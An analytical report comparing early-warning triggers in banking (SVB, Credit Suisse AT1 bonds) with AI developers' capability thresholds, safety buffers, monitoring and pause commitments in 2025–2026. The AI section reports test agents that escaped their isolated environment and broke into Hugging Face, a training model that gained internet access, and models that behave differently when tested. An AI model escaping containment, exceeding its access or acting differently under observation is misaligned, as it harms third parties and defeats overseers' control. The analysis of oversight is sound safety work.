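
SVB's share price moved earliest, but its fall was hard to interpret. It fell through 2022, while the bank's technology clients were also doing badly, then held fairly steady until 8 March. A week before that, 23 of the 24 analysts covering the shares rated them "buy" or "hold", and the credit rating agencies hadn't changed their ratings.

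SVB's unrealised losses on its bonds were the clearest early measure, because they had grown as large as its equity four months before the run. SVB said it did not intend to sell the bonds. That would be a good answer from a CLO, whose investors can't demand their money early. But 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, and those depositors had strong reason to withdraw before others did. A trigger on unrealised losses would therefore give fewer false alarms if it also took account of how quickly a bank's depositors could withdraw.

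A 2018 law and the rules that followed in 2019 had spared banks of SVB's size some stricter requirements. The Federal Reserve calculates that under the earlier rules SVB would have had to subtract losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale, and its ratio would have been 10.4%. In 2023 regulators proposed restoring this deduction for more large banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* reports that some banks would have come close to 6.5% if they had subtracted their unrealised losses. But SVB would still have been well capitalised, because most of its losses were on the held-to-maturity bonds. If those losses had also been subtracted, with the same tax relief, its ratio would have been about 0.5%.

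The earlier rules would also have made SVB hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The bank would have failed this test in every month from March 2022. The shortfall in February 2023 was about $14bn, a third of what depositors took out on the first day of the run. Covering that shortfall would hardly have mattered in the run, but a trigger based on the test would have fired a year earlier.

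Supervisors had plenty of warnings about Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and acted slowly. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, they spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action and had not delivered it when SVB failed. They had scheduled a review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes how SVB changed its risk-management assumptions to reduce the measured risk instead of managing the risk itself, much as some CLO managers made their own readings look better. In May 2023 the estimated cost to the insurance fund was $16.1bn.

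### Contingent convertibles and Credit Suisse

A contingent convertible bond pays interest until its trigger fires. It then turns into shares or loses its value, which reduces the bank's debts when the bank can least afford them. Banks began issuing these bonds after 2008 so that investors would absorb losses before taxpayers did. Many count as Additional Tier 1 (AT1) capital. They usually have two triggers. One fires when the bank's common-equity ratio falls below a set level, and the other fires when a regulator judges that the bank can't survive without help.

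Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had ratio triggers at 7% or below. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, and less than three months later it needed a state-backed rescue because its customers were leaving. A trigger at 15% would have fired, but it would have done so at many healthy banks too.

On 19 March 2023 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds as part of its takeover by UBS. Borel & Barbey's *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court has annulled FINMA's decision* (2025) puts the amount at 16.5bn Swiss francs. FINMA based the order partly on an emergency ordinance the government had just issued. Shareholders received some UBS shares, although they normally rank behind bondholders. About 3,000 investors and other parties appealed.

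In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the order in a test case. According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the event required by the contract had not happened, since the bank still met its capital requirements, and the relevant article of the ordinance was unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, and the administrative court then suspended the other cases. In March 2026, Lindemann's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (2026) reported that the Federal Supreme Court would review the write-off.

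The ratio trigger was easy to verify but would have contributed nothing to the rescue. The regulator acted in time, but three years later the bank's bondholders still didn't know whether the action was lawful. A contract could reduce this legal uncertainty by defining the regulator's trigger more precisely, for example as any grant of emergency state support, but the trigger would still fire only once the bank needed rescuing.

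### Two share prices, or none

Share prices are public and change by the minute, without the delay of accounting reports, so several economists have proposed converting the bonds when the bank's share price falls to a set level. But conversion itself changes the value of a share. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that a bond with this kind of trigger generally has no single consistent price.

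Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and $10m of convertible bonds, and that $70m remains for shareholders and bondholders after it has paid its other debts. The bonds convert into 10 million new shares if the share price is $5 or less. If investors expect no conversion, the bondholders get $10m and each share is worth $6 ($60m/10m), which is above $5, so the bonds don't convert. If investors expect conversion, 20 million shares divide the $70m and each is worth $3.50, which is below $5, so the bonds do convert. Both prices fit the contract, and the bank's assets are the same in each case.

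The bondholders would much prefer the lower price, because their $10m bond would become shares worth $35m. They could try to push the price down to $5 by selling borrowed shares.

If $58m remains and the bonds convert into only 1 million shares, no share price is consistent with the contract. Without conversion, a share is worth $48m/10m, or $4.80, which is low enough to trigger conversion. With conversion, it is worth $58m/11m, or about $5.27, which is too high to trigger it.

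Both problems disappear if the bonds convert into 2 million shares, because at $5 each the shares are worth exactly $10m and conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. The bonds then convert whenever $60m or less remains, and there is only one possible price. But because shareholders lose nothing to bondholders, the threat of conversion doesn't discourage managers from taking risks, which Sundaresan and Wang regard as a serious drawback.

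Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the main theorem behind this result. The example above still works, but it assumes that investors set the price once, before it is compared with the trigger. In real markets, investors allow for a possible conversion long before it happens. Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri showed in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure* (2016) that continuous trading largely removes the case of two prices. The case of no price remains when conversion benefits shareholders. A designer should therefore choose conversion terms that hurt shareholders, which also gives managers a reason to be careful.

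### When the price already includes the rescue

Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott raised a different objection in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). If a supervisor uses the share price to decide whether a bank needs help, and investors expect that help, the price will already include its value.

Suppose a weak bank's shares would be worth $4 without help, and the supervisor provides help worth $3 a share whenever the value without help is below $5. Investors who know this will pay $7, the same price they would pay for a sound bank whose shares are worth $7 without help, so the supervisor can't tell from the price which bank is weak. If she therefore helps neither, investors stop expecting help and the weak bank's price drops to $4, from which she can infer that she should have stepped in.

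This happens only because the action raises the share price. If the supervisor's action cost the weak bank's shareholders $3 a share, the weak bank's share price would be $1 and the sound bank's would still be $7, so she could easily tell them apart. The objection is therefore much stronger against triggers for rescues and capital injections than against triggers for closures or conversions that dilute shareholders.

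Bond, Goldstein and Prescott propose combining the price with what supervisors learn from inspections. A price of $7 means the unaided value is either $4 or $7. If the supervisor's own estimate is never wrong by as much as $1.50, she can always tell which. With a less accurate estimate, she will sometimes be unsure. Market prices are therefore most useful to a supervisor who already knows the bank fairly well, and they can't replace inspections.

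Averaging the share price over several weeks makes manipulation harder. If a bondholder pushes the price from $6 to $4 for one day, a 20-day average falls by only 10 cents. But such an average would have missed SVB's collapse, because the 60% fall on 9 March would have lowered it by about 3%, and the bank closed the next morning.

*Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger* (McDonald, 2009) proposed bonds that convert only if the bank's share price and an index of financial companies are both low. This would prevent an attack on one bank's shares from causing conversion, and would concentrate conversions in general crises, when new capital is hardest to find. A bank that got into trouble alone, as SVB initially did, would get no relief from its bonds.

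A falling share price or a rise in bets against the shares could instead trigger an inspection. A false alarm would take up some examiner time, and the inspection would provide the information that the price lacks. Bets against SVB began to rise in April 2022, 13 months before supervisors were scheduled to review its interest-rate risk.

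## AI capability thresholds and their safety margins

AI developers test their own models for specific dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, before release and sometimes during training. Each developer's safety framework defines how much ability is too much and what safeguards the developer then needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, many frameworks require a halt.

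Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the developer would hold back a release, and eight state when it would stop development. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

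OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

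A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it loses that ability once somebody steals or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For that kind of loss, the limit is the moment when a dangerous model's weights leave the company.

### Compute, capability and outcome

A threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can trigger action before training starts, because the developer has to plan the run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce the same ability with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take a ninth as many in two years, and a fixed threshold will miss it. *Thresholds for Frontier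 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using compute at most as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

A capability threshold triggers later because the developer needs at least a partly trained model to test, but it measures something much closer to the harm. To apply an outcome threshold, the kind Meta has used, the developer starts from a catastrophe and works out how someone could cause it, then asks whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible when nothing else would. The answer is more relevant than a test score but takes more judgement, because it depends on what attackers can already do and how well their targets are defended.

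Recorded harm would be the surest measure, but it comes too late if the loss is irreversible. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of disaster per flight hour because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no such records, which is largely why most of them base their thresholds on capability.

### What the buffer must cover

Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level. Its "early warning evaluations" are meant to detect when a model has reached the alert threshold, while it is still far enough from the dangerous level that it won't get there before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. METR's December 2025 list gives version 3.0 as the framework then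 in use.

The first version, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given performance doubles the effective compute of a run that uses it.

Anthropic's original policy also quantified the buffer. The company would design its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous capability was expected. It would run them at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

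Suppose the tests trigger a warning at 1 unit of effective compute, the capability appears at 6, and training adds a unit every 20 days. A model tested just before 1 unit will pass, and the next test comes 60 days later, at about 4 units. That leaves 40 days before the model reaches 6. If the tests take four weeks to run and interpret, the company has 12 days left to put safeguards in place.

Because a developer can stop training, those 12 days have to cover only the time needed to test the model and decide what to do. They would be far too short if training had to continue, as an epidemic does while officials prepare their response. Building the safeguards can take much longer, provided the company is willing to wait.

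A halt doesn't stop every kind of progress. Users and developers keep finding better prompts, and they connect models to tools such as web browsers and programs that let a model check its own work. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance on a relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would.

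If a fivefold gain of this sort arrives between two tests that are fourfold apart, the buffer needs to be twentyfold, more than three times what Anthropic allowed. A company that retests regularly catches some of these gains while it still controls the model. Once the weights are public, retesting can only measure how much more dangerous the model has become, so a developer that plans to publish them needs a buffer large enough to cover every improvement users might later find.

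### Tripwires and limit evals

A buffer also needs a definite capability at its far end. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing it. A tripwire is a capability that requires stated safeguards once it appears, with development or release delayed if necessary. Karnofsky wanted tripwires only where the safeguards are hard to build and the damage could be enormous, such as a substantial chance of losses above $10bn or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100bn. Quick, cheap safeguards don't need a tripwire because a company can adopt them as soon as the risk seems plausible.

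He also wanted the expected reduction in damage to exceed the cost of the safeguards, including the benefits lost through delay. This is the cost–loss rule again. If safeguards and delay cost $1bn and would prevent 90% of a $100bn loss, they are worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1.1%. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but a developer may be able to tell whether it is nearer to one in ten or one in a million.

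Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for. For example, a model might answer written questions about pathogens and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Failing an easy test was therefore good evidence that a model was safe, but passing one was only weak evidence that it was dangerous. Karnofsky proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon.

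Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would usually run cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that lacks one of those skills should fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no harder test would be available to show it. Karnofsky argued that in that case the developer should act as if the model had crossed the tripwire.

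The weak point is the claim that the screening test measures a necessary skill. A model might do badly on a written exam about laboratory methods and still guide an amateur successfully by looking up each answer. Developers could check for this by occasionally running the limit eval on a model that has failed the screening test.

### What a test cannot rule out

A capability test shows only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails may still be able to do the task, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too few tools or too little computing time. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison commit the developer to looking for a model's full capability.

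A model that fails every attempt in testing may still succeed for an attacker who can try many more times. If it fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate is almost certain to succeed at least once. This matters most for tasks like hacking, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

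Weak prompts and missing tools both make tests underestimate a model's capability. AI developers would have to add the full bias to the safety margin, as reactor engineers do, but they have to guess its size. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

Tests can also overstate ability if the answers were in the training data. When OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra in 2026, it got a perfect score on a hacking benchmark. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had seen some of the material. It built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. This testing was much closer to a limit eval and helped settle the model's rating.

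### OpenAI's cyber designations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The AI agents in the test were meant to work separately, but they began to cooperate, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened after OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity and before it gave its first Critical one.

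| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early signs of agents evading their restrictions |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it treats as High |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
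| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's own posts, including *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

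Astra took no part in the break-in, so the table does not show a threshold that fired weeks after the model had already done the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the harm to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The August and September announcements therefore do not show how OpenAI rated that internal model.

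For Astra, the trigger worked roughly as intended. OpenAI began taking precautions when it thought the model might be Critical, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out moves the trigger earlier without changing the threshold, but it causes more false alarms. OpenAI finished strengthening Astra's safeguards before release, although it had already built the model when it raised the alarm.

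The High rating in February had given OpenAI about six months' notice that Critical might be next, but OpenAI didn't use all of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new security standard. At the pace OpenAI worked, preparing for Critical took longer than the warning allowed.

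### Did the threshold miss the internal model?

Several safety experts thought the internal model had been Critical all along. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, agreed, based on a plain reading of the framework. But he conceded the wording left room for dispute, because the flaws the agents exploited may not have included "all severity levels".

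OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the internal model that rating. In its August summary of the incident, OpenAI didn't state a rating for that model or argue against the critics' reading.

The critics have a good case on the second part of the definition, which requires a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. The agents had a test to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. It's debatable whether Hugging Face's systems count as well defended. It's also unclear how to rate a model when many copies of it work together, as they did in the break-in, because the framework rates individual models. A test of agents working alone would have underestimated what they could do together.

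If the critics are right, OpenAI failed to recognize that a model was Critical and developed it without the safeguards its own framework required. If they are wrong, a model below the Critical threshold was able to break into another company, so the threshold is too high for models that run inside OpenAI with weak safeguards.

A compute threshold probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had earlier called the model even more capable (OpenAI, 2026).

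The framework's High level did not close the gap, because its main safeguards apply before release. It also calls for protection against misbehaving models that a company uses heavily internally. When critics raised this in February, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Johnson pointed out that the agents in July had clearly shown it.

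OpenAI's own explanation emphasizes safeguards more than ratings. The company had switched off its usual protections to measure the models' full ability, and had not applied its monitoring to these tests. It says that the protections on its released models would have prevented the break-in, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before it. Both claims come from checks made after the event, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result probably overstates how effective they are. To measure capability accurately, testers have to remove some of the safeguards, which makes the test itself dangerous if the model is more capable than they expected.

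People noticed early signs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the managers handling a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. Six weeks was plenty of time to stop a test, but OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to act on those signs.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI has since added a trigger based on models' behaviour to its existing one based on their capabilities. Automated monitors look for unauthorised behaviour and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding it. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Requiring evidence to continue rather than to pause makes sense because a pause is easy to reverse. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

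The summer pauses were broader. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let jobs resume one by one. It halted one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

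It's unclear which trigger caused this. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote in its September post that it paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The halt announced on 7 August covered only the work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. The break-in, a lagging measure, seems to have prompted at least part of the wider pause.

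The halt was also less complete than the framework appears to promise, because smaller training runs and tests continued throughout. For a Critical model, OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company could argue that it had specified the standard by then and was bringing its systems up to it, but because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI also decides for itself when that condition is met.

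A second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a later account by OpenAI. The article also reports that OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards.

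Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a model more capable than Astra has no further cyber threshold to cross. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but no post on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November announces a new version.

### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the company weakened this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that, under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

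Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones set the pace. Stopping alone does set a developer back. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it calls for shared standards. But a company's lead doesn't affect how dangerous its model is. A pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when several developers are close together, which is also when each is under the most pressure to cut corners.

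The new policy doesn't prevent Anthropic from pausing. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Without a firm commitment to halt, though, the buffer has to be much larger. In the earlier example, the capability appeared at 6 units of effective compute, and training added a unit every 20 days. If safeguards take 100 days to build and training continues during that time, a test has to fire by the time the model reaches 1 unit. If tests are spaced at fourfold increases in effective compute, the trigger level has to be a quarter of a unit. The buffer is then 24-fold instead of sixfold, before any allowance for better prompts and tools.

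## Triggers on the pace of AI development

The 24-fold buffer is large enough only if development doesn't speed up. If AI models take over some of the research that produces their successors, training might add a unit of effective compute every four days instead of every 20. The model would then gain 25 units in the 100 days it takes to build the safeguards, and no test could give enough warning to keep it within a limit of 6 units. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore need triggers based on how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as on what a model can do.

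### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical in self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A Critical rating in self-improvement carries the same duty to halt as one in cybersecurity.

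A model reaches the earlier High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Safety at the Critical level will take large investments in research, operations and security, and OpenAI intends the High level to give it time to make them. It wants to have made significant progress by the time a model reaches High. But the only safeguard it lists for High is a stricter security standard, so a model could pass through that level while the other work fell behind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to Critical models. The revision OpenAI promised in August does not seem to have appeared yet.

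The lagging indicator fits badly with OpenAI's reason for having it. The company fears that research at this pace would produce new risks faster than its oversight could identify them, yet the indicator triggers only after that pace has lasted several months. Waiting keeps a brief jump from triggering it, as extra months would have done for the Sahm rule, but here each month of waiting brings five months' worth of new capability.

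### The case that it fires too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, argues that the threshold fires too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed it.

The critique estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator fired, which is a little high. If the pace jumps to five times normal and "several months" means six, the total is 30 months. If it means four, the total is 20. But a sudden jump is unlikely. If the pace climbed steadily to five times normal over a year, 36 months of progress would accumulate before the six months began, so the critique's objection still holds.

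The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, also comes late. It precedes only the acceleration that such an agent would cause, and by the time one exists, AI development is already most of the way to the danger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so this indicator might fire only when the company reaches that goal.

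The other two complaints reinforce each other. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or explain how to compare one with another, which leaves much to the judgement of its own staff. An internal advisory group recommends a rating, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. When OpenAI first used the 2025 framework, it reported that this group had placed o3 and o4-mini below High in all three risk categories. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only category in the later GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators.

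### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic uses a factor of two instead of five. Six months at twice the normal pace bring only 12 months of progress, so this trigger acts much earlier, but a doubling is harder to tell apart from an ordinary good year.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

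METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Later estimates of the acceleration did not settle whether they had. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces these estimates from at least 1.5 in September's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 in November, when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone relying only on released models would have seen the acceleration later and thought it smaller.

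The November figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 with its growth before then, and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

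With an interval that wide, a trigger set at two will often fire late. Reactor engineers and fisheries scientists would lower the trigger level to allow for the error. If METR's interval reflects the usual precision, a trigger that has a 95% chance of firing when the true ratio reaches two must be set at about 1.5. September's estimate would have been borderline, and the Haiku estimate would have set it off.

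The ratio also depends on whether the criterion counts all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, so counting only that part would reduce a ratio of 1.9 to about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the baseline too low. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, nonetheless concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed its threshold.

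Outside measurement partly answers the complaint about self-certification. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster, and promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but Anthropic could say whether it has crossed its own threshold without revealing them.

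### Measuring the work instead of the result

Benchmark growth lags, because it reflects faster research only after that research has produced a better model. The share of research that AI does should rise earlier. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings.

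Converting that share into a speed requires an assumption about the remaining work. If the work that Claude leads takes no time and everything else takes as long as before, a 26% share makes research 1.35 times as fast, a 50% share makes it twice as fast, and an 80% share makes it five times as fast. In practice Claude also helps with work that people lead, which may be why the benchmark figure is higher than 1.35. The index is therefore more useful for triggering an alert than for triggering a halt.

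Staff surveys are the least reliable measure. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. The estimate is also compatible with a much smaller effect on the whole company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast but does not speed up the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, research as a whole goes only twice as fast.

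### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The LessWrong critique instead proposes a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This trigger is clearly better than "a superhuman research-scientist agent" because two evaluators using the same tasks should get similar results.

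Suppose the limit is a task horizon of two months of full-time work, or roughly 340 hours, and safeguards take eight months to build while development continues. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), puts the doubling time of these horizons at roughly four months. The horizon would double twice while the safeguards were being built, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the limit, or 85 hours. But the acceleration that the trigger is supposed to detect would also shorten the warning it gives. If AI sped up research until horizons doubled every two months, there would be four doublings in the same period, and the trigger would have to be set at about 21 hours.

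None of these levels can be measured reliably at present. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In spring 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 to 85 hours in less than ten months. Some model may therefore pass the 85-hour trigger level by early 2027, perhaps sooner, since 16 hours was a minimum.

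Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but someone has to write them and measure how long they take people, and timing a person on a two-month task takes two months. A developer that did stop at two months could leave out the eight months for building safeguards, but it would still need a measurement to know when to stop.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has no such ceiling. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to set shared limits on development.

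Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

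OpenAI's text is a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* give the scores at which Pachocki says new abilities appeared. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
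|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI's work on open mathematics problems shows why a developer might want such a measure. The company had been giving its models these problems for over a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, important results came one after another. A count of solved problems would have given little warning of this change, but perplexity had been falling for months.

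Log-perplexity has also been falling much faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which show a fall of about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Suppose safeguards take eight months to put in place and must be ready before log-perplexity reaches 0.70. The trigger would then have to fire at 0.80 at the new rate, compared with 0.715 at the old one. OpenAI has already built a model at 0.76, which is past the 0.80 trigger.

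These figures also bear on the self-improvement threshold. The new speed is 7.1 times the old one and had lasted about nine months when OpenAI published the data. If OpenAI measured a generation by perplexity, this pace would satisfy the fivefold condition. Its models still wouldn't count as Critical, because the condition covers only improvement that a model causes, and OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The ratio is also high because earlier progress was so slow. But a threshold is hard to defend against the complaint that nobody can measure it when an unstated choice of measure determines whether the company has passed it.

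### What perplexity misses

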